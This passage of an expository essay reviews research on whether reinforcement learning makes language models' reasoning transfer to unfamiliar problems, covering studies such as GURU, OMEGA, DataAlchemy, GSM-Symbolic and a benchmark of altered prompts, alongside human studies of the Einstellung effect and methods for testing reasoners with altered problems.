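A model can learn from reinforcement only if it sometimes produces a right answer to reward. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, turned this into a formula. GRPO is the group-scoring method used for DeepSeek-R1. Ni and colleagues considered a standard version of the training goal, which rewards right answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor *a*, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly was *Q* before training, its chance afterwards is

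*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*).

If *a* is 20, a 50% chance of answering a question correctly rises to 95%, a 1% chance rises to 17%, and a 0.01% chance rises only to 0.2%. A chance of zero stays at zero.

This helps explain why the same training affects different models differently. In tests by Ni and colleagues, one Qwen model gained 31.2 points on mathematics and 5.2 on a clinical test, while a Llama model gained 1.4 on mathematics and 16.7 on the clinical test. They also trained small models from scratch on string-manipulation tasks, and found that reinforcement learning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks only when those tasks overlapped substantially with what the models had already learned. Zhang and colleagues' results on rare story settings support the same conclusion.

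However, the formula treats each question separately, while transfer depends on how training on one question changes the answers to others. The formula also describes an ideal end point for one round of training, so it can't rule out new abilities that build up from intermediate steps.

*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provides evidence on both points. The researchers assembled GURU, a dataset of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. They trained models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six. Training on mathematics, code or science improved results in the other two. Results on logic, simulation and table problems improved only when the model had trained on that kind of problem.

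The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three domains. Reinforcement learning may mainly bring out what the model already knows in a well-covered domain, but have to teach it something new in a poorly covered one. The researchers did not vary the pretraining, so this remains an assumption, but it agrees with experiments that did.

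The models also attempted each problem many times, to test whether training had made new solutions possible or only made existing ones more reliable. On one kind of logic puzzle, the trained models solved problems that the original models did not. The 7-billion-parameter version stopped finding further solutions after 32 attempts, while the 32-billion version was still finding them at 256. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can do in practice, at least where pretraining left room for improvement.

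### Harder problems, combined skills and new approaches

Problems within one subject can be unfamiliar in quite different ways. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, built a mathematics benchmark that separates three of them, adapting a classification of creativity by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- **Exploratory** problems are harder versions of a known type. A model that has practised counting the rectangles in an eight-sided figure has to count them in a twelve-sided one.
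- **Compositional** problems combine skills that the model learned separately. After practice at finding common divisors of whole numbers and at solving polynomial equations, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative** problems look familiar but need a different approach. In practice, the model counts the words it can form from a few letters by listing cases. The test asks how many words of length *n* it can form from three letters when each may appear at most *n* − 1 times. Listing cases is hopeless, but there are 3ⁿ words in all and only three break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

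Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on familiar problems and on each kind of unfamiliar one. Exploratory transfer was often good. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a project summary by one of the researchers, gives average gains of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. On a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels and reached 83% on harder puzzles. But the benefit disappeared at higher difficulty. On common-divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth and hardest level stayed at 3%, whether training had covered two levels or four.

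Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills usually rose by less than 6 points. In further tests, gains reached 7.5 to 15 points when the two skills were closely related, and shrank or disappeared when a less similar skill replaced one of them.

On transformative problems, which need a new approach, accuracy often stayed at zero after training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simplest cases. On problems about the rank of a matrix (a grid of numbers), training raised accuracy on the familiar version by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative version from 70% to 40%.

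A fall in accuracy on longer problems does not by itself show that a method has failed to transfer. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve 82% of ten-step problems but only 13% of hundred-step problems, using the same method throughout. Sun and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2025 and found that the accuracy of all four fell towards zero as problems grew more complex, partly because errors accumulated and partly because the models avoided tedious calculations. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

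The required form of the answer can hide a skill too. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of how a grid of colours changes, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Accuracy fell sharply when the rule stayed the same but the size of the grid changed. When they asked for a short program that applied the rule, rather than for the finished grid, the models solved some puzzles they had not solved directly.

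Under the right conditions, training on short problems can teach a procedure that works on long ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple model and task. The model receives the links of two separate chains in a jumbled order and a starting point on one chain, and has to name the end of that chain. Training rewards only the right final answer. The model could succeed by following the links one by one, or by wandering back and forth until it reaches the end.

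They showed that the outcome depends on whether the training includes enough starting points close to the end of the chain. If it does, the model learns to step forward along the chain with an arbitrarily small chance of error at each step, from any starting point, including ones further back than any in training. The training time needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If every training problem is long, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with length.

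On a long problem, a model early in training will almost certainly jump to a random place before reaching the end. It is then equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about whether the first step was good. Near the end of a chain, one or two correct steps often determine the answer, so the reward reinforces stepping forward. Because a forward step is the same operation everywhere on the chain, what the model learns on short problems applies to long ones.

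Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, using systems of arithmetic equations in which each unknown could depend on several others. All test problems had a complexity of 15.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems of complexity 10 or below did far better at complexity 15 than the model trained only on problems of complexity 15. Easy problems still helped when the researchers held the number of difficulty levels constant, so variety alone does not explain the result. However, training only on very simple problems failed. In a version of the task where the equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the efficient procedure of tracing the chain back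 and then calculating forward.

The proof covers a single-layer network under idealised training, and the experiments cover one kind of mathematical problem. OMEGA's results on common divisors show that easy examples are not always enough. This may be because a longer chain only repeats one easy step more times, whereas larger numbers also make each step of a division harder. In GURU, training only on hard mathematics problems also had a drawback. It improved mathematics but made the model worse at easy tasks in other domains. When a model has to handle a problem longer than any it trained on, it therefore helps to check whether its training included the easy cases and whether the longer problem really repeats the same step.

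### From small open models to frontier systems

These experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most trained them on only one or a few domains. Researchers choose such models because they can inspect the training data and afford to repeat the training. The most capable commercial models, often called frontier models, have been trained on far more domains, for example through specialist models like DeepSeek's.

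A controlled experiment on a small model can show that a cause is real, but not how large its effect is in a frontier model. The experiments described here show that large gains in mathematics can leave other domains unchanged or worse, and that on-policy training and the range of difficulty in the training problems can each make a difference. The evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more inside their training domains than outside them, but only the larger GURU model kept finding new solutions, and the largest of the three code models gained almost as much outside its domain as inside.

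We also can't learn from small models which domains a frontier model wasn't trained on. If a developer has trained a model on legal problems, its legal skill need not have carried over from mathematics. We would then need to find out whether practice in some areas of law carries over to others, and the poor transfer from finance to other knowledge-intensive tasks is a reason not to assume it does.

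A lawyer deciding how far to trust a model's analysis of an unfamiliar statute should give little weight to the model's results in competition mathematics. Its results across several areas of law are better evidence, especially if the developer can say which of those areas it left out of training.

Frontier models' success rates on different kinds of work may seem to show where their skills stop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well the company's coding agents carry out AI research tasks without human help. Their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering.

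This unevenness does not prove that skill at one task failed to transfer to the other. The coding tasks may be harder, as they might be for a person, and it may be easier to succeed at watching a process than at building something that has to work. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may keep different kinds of work for themselves in each category. The low score is also for programming, one of the domains where models get the most graded practice. If a lack of transfer were the main problem, we would expect the weakest results in the domains with the least practice.

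Improvement over time is just as hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents may have transferred skills from elsewhere, or OpenAI may have trained them on more tasks like these. Distinguishing these explanations would require training two copies of the same model, only one of them with practice on a given type of task, and testing both on tasks of equal difficulty.

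## Recognising how a familiar method goes wrong on a new problem

A judge who can read the reasoning behind a conclusion can sometimes see that a method has gone wrong, even without knowing the right answer. The signs depend on the kind of failure. A reasoner may stick with a habit that works when a better method is available, or rely on a rule that ignores the features that matter. Some reasoners drop a good method on the problems where they need it most, and others write out orderly steps that don't lead to their conclusion.

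### A habit that hides a better method

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water using jars of known sizes. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 6 = 100. People first solved several problems with this method, B − A − 2C. Later problems looked the same but had a simpler solution.

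| Jars A, B, C | Target | Habit: B − A − 2C | Simpler method: A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 (right) | 18 (wrong) |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 (right) | 20 (right) |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | 25 (right) |

With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the habit still works but takes three pourings where one would do. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, included this problem and told people to use the shortest solution, so using the habit counted as a failure. With jars of 28, 76 and 3, the habit gives the wrong amount. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) recounts that many people who have practised the habit say such a problem has no solution, while people without the practice solve it quickly. Psychologists use the term Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude, when experience with one method keeps a person from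 finding another.

A familiar method can mislead experts too. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked strong players for the quickest checkmate in a position that contained a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The players found the five-move checkmate but missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something shorter, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the five-move solution. Other experts found the three-move checkmate in a version of the position without the familiar one.

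Sheridan and Reingold studied what happens when a familiar chess move is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 club novices, who had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of four positions. Each position had a familiar move that seemed to begin a standard checkmate, but a defending piece made the checkmate impossible. In one position the familiar move was still good, though another was better, and eight experts and eight novices chose it. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it.

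In all four positions, the habit affected where players looked. On average, experts looked at the area around the familiar move within about 0.4 seconds and novices within about 0.7. When the move was a blunder, both groups gradually looked elsewhere. When it was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it until they decided, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away.

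Experts therefore seem to check the first move that occurs to them, and the check catches blunders but not second-best moves. Sheridan and Reingold's evidence on second-best moves comes from a single position, which every player saw before the three blunder positions, but the earlier chess experiment supports the same conclusion.

The effect can also be mild. Ellis and Reingold gave 60 students a string of three letters and asked them to make a five-letter word by adding two of three other letters. Correct solutions took 15.3 seconds on average when the string was a word and 13.4 seconds when the same letters were scrambled. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant.

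A judge should worry about habit mainly where an adequate answer can be mistaken for the best one, as when choosing between two treatments that both help. One sign of habit is a solution that seems more complicated than the problem needs. Another is a list of alternatives that are all variations on the first idea. If the consultant says he looked for other options, the judge should ask what they were, because the chess players also believed they were looking for other options.

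Evidence of the same effect in language models is weak. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) reports that worked examples made three models more accurate at mathematics without changing how many steps they took. The researchers interpret the models' need for several steps as a mental set, but a reasoner with no habits might need several steps too. A better test would give a problem like the one with jars of 28, 76 and 3 to models that had practised the old method and to models that had not, and compare the results.

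### A shortcut that stops working

The jar problems also show why we can't tell from a good record which rule a reasoner has learned. After the practice problems, one person may have learned to calculate B − A − 2C and another to try combinations of jars until one gives the target. Both get every practice problem right. In general, if two rules give the same answer to every case in the training distribution, we can't distinguish them by scores or feedback on those answers, however much practice of the same kind we add. We need a case where the rules give different answers. The problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 isn't one, because both rules reach the target.

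*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DataAlchemy, an artificial setting in which the problem is easy to see. Each task consists of a string of letters and one or more instructions. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instructions F1 F2, the model should write the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

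Zhao and colleagues trained one model only on tasks with the instructions F1 F2, where F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Because the instructions never varied, the model could solve these tasks either by following them or by always replacing the letters and then moving the first one. The researchers then gave the model the string HUSP with the instructions F1 F1. Two replacements move each letter 26 places, so the right answer is HUSP. The model got the first step right, writing UHFC, but then put F2 in place of the second F1 and answered HFCU.

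A shortcut can even give right answers to unfamiliar problems. When a model trained on F1 F2 had to do F2 F1, all its final answers were right and all its intermediate results were wrong. It was still working in the old order, which makes no difference to the answer with these two operations. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with F2 and a third operation that reverses the string. The order of these two does matter, and accuracy on the swapped order was zero. Someone who checked only the final answers in the first experiment would have concluded that the skill transferred perfectly.

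A judge can look for a shortcut by comparing the reasoning with the details of the problem. The reasoning is suspect if it includes something that belongs to the usual problem but not to this one, as F2 did, or never uses the feature that makes this problem unusual. For example, a model's analysis of an unfamiliar statute might apply an exemption that exists only in a better-known law.

Mistakes on very easy cases are another sign. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions by a teaching program, each written as a starting board followed by a list of moves. It then solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards. The model could not have memorised the answers,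 because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model assigned a probability of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none of these. The solved board still appeared a million times in training, because every solution ended with it, followed by a mark meaning that the puzzle was finished. If the model had learned to use only the current position of the tiles, it would have written the mark as soon as it was given a solved board. It must also have relied on something else that was always true in training, perhaps that a long list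 of moves came before the mark.

A model that can solve hard puzzles may fail on easy ones if its training didn't include them. We tend to assume it can solve both because people normally learn easy puzzles before hard ones.

### A sound method that the reasoner abandons

A reasoner can learn the right method and still not use it on an unfamiliar problem. For example, many of the market children in Kolkata and Delhi gave up their own reliable arithmetic for half-learned school procedures. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) measured how often a language model did something similar.

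The model was given a short program that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. One program, for example, replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next, and the last digit with the difference between it and the first. If the output is 22, the input must be two digits that differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work.

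One way to solve such a problem is to work backwards from the output, choosing a digit or two and calculating the rest. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess complete inputs and run the program on each. Pang and Wang used another language model to classify the responses, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 sampled responses.

Pang and Wang trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by RLVR on 50,000 of these problems. The problems used 18 programs and had outputs of four to six digits. On similar problems with six new programs, the model's accuracy was about 90%, and it used derivation in 85% of its responses. The researchers then changed the problems in four ways:

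- They asked for three to six inputs instead of two.
- They used longer outputs, of six to ten digits.
- They combined longer outputs with more inputs.
- They used programs whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input. In training, the two had always been the same length.

Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs. Under the other three changes, the model used derivation in fewer than 50% of its responses. Accuracy fell furthest, to 6%, when the program changed the length of the string. In most failures, the model tried one combination of digits after another until it reached its response length limit.

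The model was capable of derivation, and its success in training did not come from a shortcut. Pang and Wang explain the switch by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. If |Y| inputs are possible and |Y*| of them are right, finding a right one takes

*D* = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|)

bits of information. With six digits and one right input, *D* is about 20 bits. Working out one digit eliminates nine tenths of the candidates, which is worth 3.3 bits. Rejecting one complete guess eliminates a single candidate out of a million, which is worth almost nothing. If many inputs are right, though, guessing succeeds fairly often, so rewards for right answers do less to favour derivation.

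They also prove that rewarding only the final answer gives each step credit, on average, for how much it raises the chance of success, so training should favour derivation more strongly when each problem has only one right answer. They developed this theory to explain why a second model succeeded after they trained it on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one right input. The new problems were not clearly harder, and they were less like the test problems, which asked for several inputs. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the models tested on programs that change the length of the string.

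| Training problems | Responses using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several right inputs | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half with several, half with exactly one | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Adding more programs of the original kind did not help, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Pang and Wang tested their theory with two other changes that should make guessing less useful: a shorter response limit and extra restrictions on the digits. Both increased derivation, but neither matched the mixture's overall accuracy.

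Mixed training restored the use of derivation much more fully than it restored accuracy. The second model used derivation almost every time on the length-changing programs and still got nearly four fifths of the answers wrong. Abandoning the method can therefore explain only part of the first model's fall in accuracy from 90% to 6%. Much of the rest seems to come from errors in applying it. A third model, trained mostly on problems with one right input, used derivation even more often but was less accurate than the second. On one long problem, it set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and gave two wrong answers.

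Pang and Wang also looked for the point where each model settled on a strategy. They could predict the first model's strategy better than chance from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, but they could do this for the second model only after it had gone through the program. The first model may have been choosing out of habit, but it had already read the whole problem, so its early choice could still have depended on the details.

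The main results come from one model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its abilities. A Llama model reached only 27.1% accuracy on the familiar kind of problem after training. A newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps, and Pang and Wang excluded it as too strong for the study. The experiment shows that a model can abandon a sound method, but it doesn't show how often more capable models do so.

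In written reasoning, it is fairly easy to spot when the reasoner stops using the structure of the problem and starts guessing, because the text gets longer and more repetitive without ruling out many possibilities. A judge will notice this more easily after reading how the same reasoner handled a familiar case.

### Orderly steps that don't support the answer

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat orderly steps as evidence for the answer when a problem falls outside the model's training distribution, where they describe its reasoning as a "brittle mirage".

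Their best evidence comes from a model trained on three of the four possible pairs of instructions in DataAlchemy: F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1. On familiar pairs, such models got every step and every answer right. On F2 F2, the model wrote the correct intermediate result every time, but its final answer was right in only 0.01% of cases, so checking only the intermediate result would not have revealed the errors.

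Models also kept to the length of their training examples. A model trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of three or five letters. Given IGLLQ and the instructions F1 F2, it answered TYYV, which has four letters, when the right answer was TYYDV. Another model, trained on tasks with two instructions, padded out its working when a task had only one.

Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that such experiments cannot support a conclusion about reasoning in general. He argues that following F1 and F2 is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has made a mistake. He also thinks that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and points out that the study has no human comparison, although people also rely on templates and fail outside their own fields.

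The revised study partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing models on DataAlchemy tasks. On new combinations of familiar instructions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 8.5% right and a Qwen model with 14 billion got 0.01%.

The fine-tuning used about three million examples of a very narrow task (24,000 steps of 128 examples each). Training of that kind can itself make a model rigid, and the experiments on imitating mathematical solutions showed how much it can damage other abilities. The results show that a large model can learn a narrow routine, but not that the same model relies on narrow routines when it reasons about a problem in ordinary language.

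The most extreme tests were also impossible to pass, because they used an instruction that had never appeared in training. Someone who had seen only F2 could not know what F1 meant, so we can't learn anything about reasoning from a score of zero there. The test on F2 F2 is fairer, because the model had seen F2 in both positions. But with only three pairs to learn from, memorising three routines would fit the training data as well as learning to follow instructions, so the model may have taken a shortcut here too.

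Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem, which states that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

Here "error" means average loss, *B* is the largest possible loss on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so it can't show that error must be high. It also gives no information once Δ reaches one half, because the limit is then at least *B*, which the error can never exceed. This includes any test that contains only new combinations, since Δ is then 1.

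Pang and Wang's results also count against the broad claim. Their model had to choose between approaches, as Goedecke asks, and it began with ordinary language training. It solved about 90% of problems involving programs it had never trained on, though these shared components with the training programs. Its reasoning failed under larger changes, but a model that could only repeat the routines from its training would have failed on the new programs too.

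Zhao and colleagues have good evidence for the narrower conclusion that correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer, or the reverse. On F2 F2 the steps were right and the answers wrong, and when the order of F1 and F2 changed, the steps were wrong and the answers right. Someone judging a response can check for this mismatch by covering up the conclusion, working out what the last step implies, and comparing the two. A lawyer could do the same with a model's analysis of a statute by deciding what follows from its reading of each clause before looking at its conclusion.

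## Testing a reasoner on altered and unfamiliar problems

A judge can test a reasoner without knowing what it learned from, by taking a kind of problem it solves well and changing only the feature its method may depend on. A reasoner with a general method should do about as well as before, while one that relied on a shortcut should do worse, often giving exactly the answers the shortcut would produce. This works for a model whose developer keeps the training data secret and for a consultant who can't explain where an intuition comes from.

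### How to design an altered problem

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Reasoning or Reciting?* whether language models that could add two-digit numbers had learned addition in general or only in base 10. They noted that almost every sum people write down is in base 10, so the skill might depend on the base. Then they changed the base and kept the rest of the task the same. In base 9 there is no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten.

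*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses the example of adding 75 and 48 in base 9. In the units column, 5 + 8 makes one nine and four units, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes one nine and three units, so the answer is 134. Someone who keeps to base 10 will answer 123. The choice of numbers matters. A model that ignored the instruction would still get 21 + 34 right, because the sum is 55 in both bases.

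A wrong answer might only mean that the model didn't understand the change. Wu and colleagues therefore added a control question that was much easier than the task but still depended on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 20 has understood the instruction. If it still can't add in base 9, the problem is its method of adding.

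They built altered versions of 11 tasks in this way. One used an invented programming language, identical to Python except that it numbered list positions from one instead of zero. Another swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, usually passed the control questions, but all four did substantially worse on the altered tasks. Most scores were still better than chance, so the models seem to have had some general skill as well as procedures tied to the usual conditions.

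Keeping the difficulty constant is the hardest part of the design. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Transposing a melody has a similar problem, since a musician may first recall the tune in its usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

In arithmetic, unfamiliarity explains the models' errors better than extra difficulty does. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. If extra difficulty explained the errors, the results should have gone the other way, because numbers are longer in base 8 than in base 9, and base 16 has more new digits than base 11. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

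A judge should also repeat the test, because language models' outputs are partly random and a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A person will remember the question, so it is better to test people with several problems of the same kind.

The last step is to give the same problems to people. If their scores also fall, that suggests the altered version is harder in itself. Wu and colleagues did not do this. They suggest that people might be slower under unfamiliar conditions but would succeed with enough time. That is worth testing, because many of the market children in Kolkata and Delhi failed at school versions of sums they did every day.

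### New numbers in old problems

Altered problems also help with test contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. A good score may then come from memory. Benchmarks that have been on the web for years are especially vulnerable, because developers collect training text from the web.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Accuracy tended to fall on the new versions. The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured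 Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the simpler test, in which only names and numbers change, with a statistical model that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. The difference between old and new versions was significant for only 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this explained some or all of the decline in several of the remaining cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data, although many people had taken the earlier results as evidence that language models don't really reason.

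Newer models seem to do better with distracting clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies several kinds of change to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting material or a lot of extra text. The stronger models also mostly handled new formats and paraphrases.

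That improvement is hard to interpret because the altered problems have been public since 2024, and developers may have trained newer models on similar ones. A judge can avoid this by writing new alterations and keeping them private.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. They kept 432 of the prompts private to prevent contamination. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. In one prompt, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

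Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate this from the six runs. A prompt's score is the share of the 15 ways to choose four runs in which all four are right. If five of the six runs are right, that share is 5 of 15, or one third. The family score is the product of the four prompt scores, so a model with 23 of its 24 answers right in a family has an accuracy of 96% and a family score of 33%.

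| Model | Accuracy on a single run | At least one of four runs right | All four runs right | Whole family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
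| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on single runs and 85.8% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because a single error in 16 answers counts as failure. How large a drop we should expect depends on how the errors are distributed.

| How a model with 97% accuracy makes its errors | Expected family score |
|---|---|
| Each answer has its own independent 3% chance of being wrong | 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% |
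| Each prompt is always right or always wrong, independently of the others | 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% |
| All four prompts in a family are right or wrong together | 97% |

If the models' errors were independent, their family score would have been much lower, so the gap between 97% and 86% doesn't by itself show that models are unusually sensitive to small changes. The actual score is closest to the one in the second row, which means the best models' errors are mostly tied to particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It got at least one of four runs right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so asking it the same question again would hardly ever reveal an error.

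If a model gives an important answer, asking about a slightly different case might reveal more. The second answer should follow from the same reasoning, so the two can be checked for consistency. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on only one of the four prompts.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because these models nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. This is a weak test of ability, since a model that solved three prompts but could never solve the fourth would pass it. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and on those prompts the model may well lack an ability the task needs.

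Some of the prompts may also be harder than they look. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs on that variant, and 11 on the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked the family for ambiguity, but they gave people only the original prompts, so we don't know how many people would fail on that variant.

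#### People and models make different errors

Four people attempted each original prompt using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers kept the prompts that at least three of them solved. Even so, people got 90.8% of the remaining originals right, below the leading models' accuracy on the full set. All four people solved just 86 of the 136 prompts kept. Nobody measured how often one person could get 16 answers in a row right, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether people are more reliable than models.

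People and models have trouble with different kinds of problems. Before the researchers removed the harder originals, people were most accurate on vision problems (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%). The models scored 98% on mathematical originals and 83% on vision. A judge therefore can't predict where a model will go wrong from their own sense of which problems are easy.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Only 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question instead of the altered one, or from accepting a false premise. Another AI model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, but a second model attributed nearly the same share to misread images. On question families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%.

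The benchmark thus mainly measures perception and consistency, and to a lesser extent whether reasoning transfers. It also wasn't designed to compare familiar with unfamiliar problems, because the researchers wrote new problems for both the originals and the variants.

Its error rates also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models failed on it at least once in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way with seven models. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the questions that those models answered reliably. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't target them directly, though they may share weaknesses with the models used for selection.

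### When the test causes the failure

A reasoner can also fail because of how the test works. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a dispute about this. It tested models on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

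Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen first objected that some answers were too long to fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a short program to generate the moves for 15 discs, models could write it.

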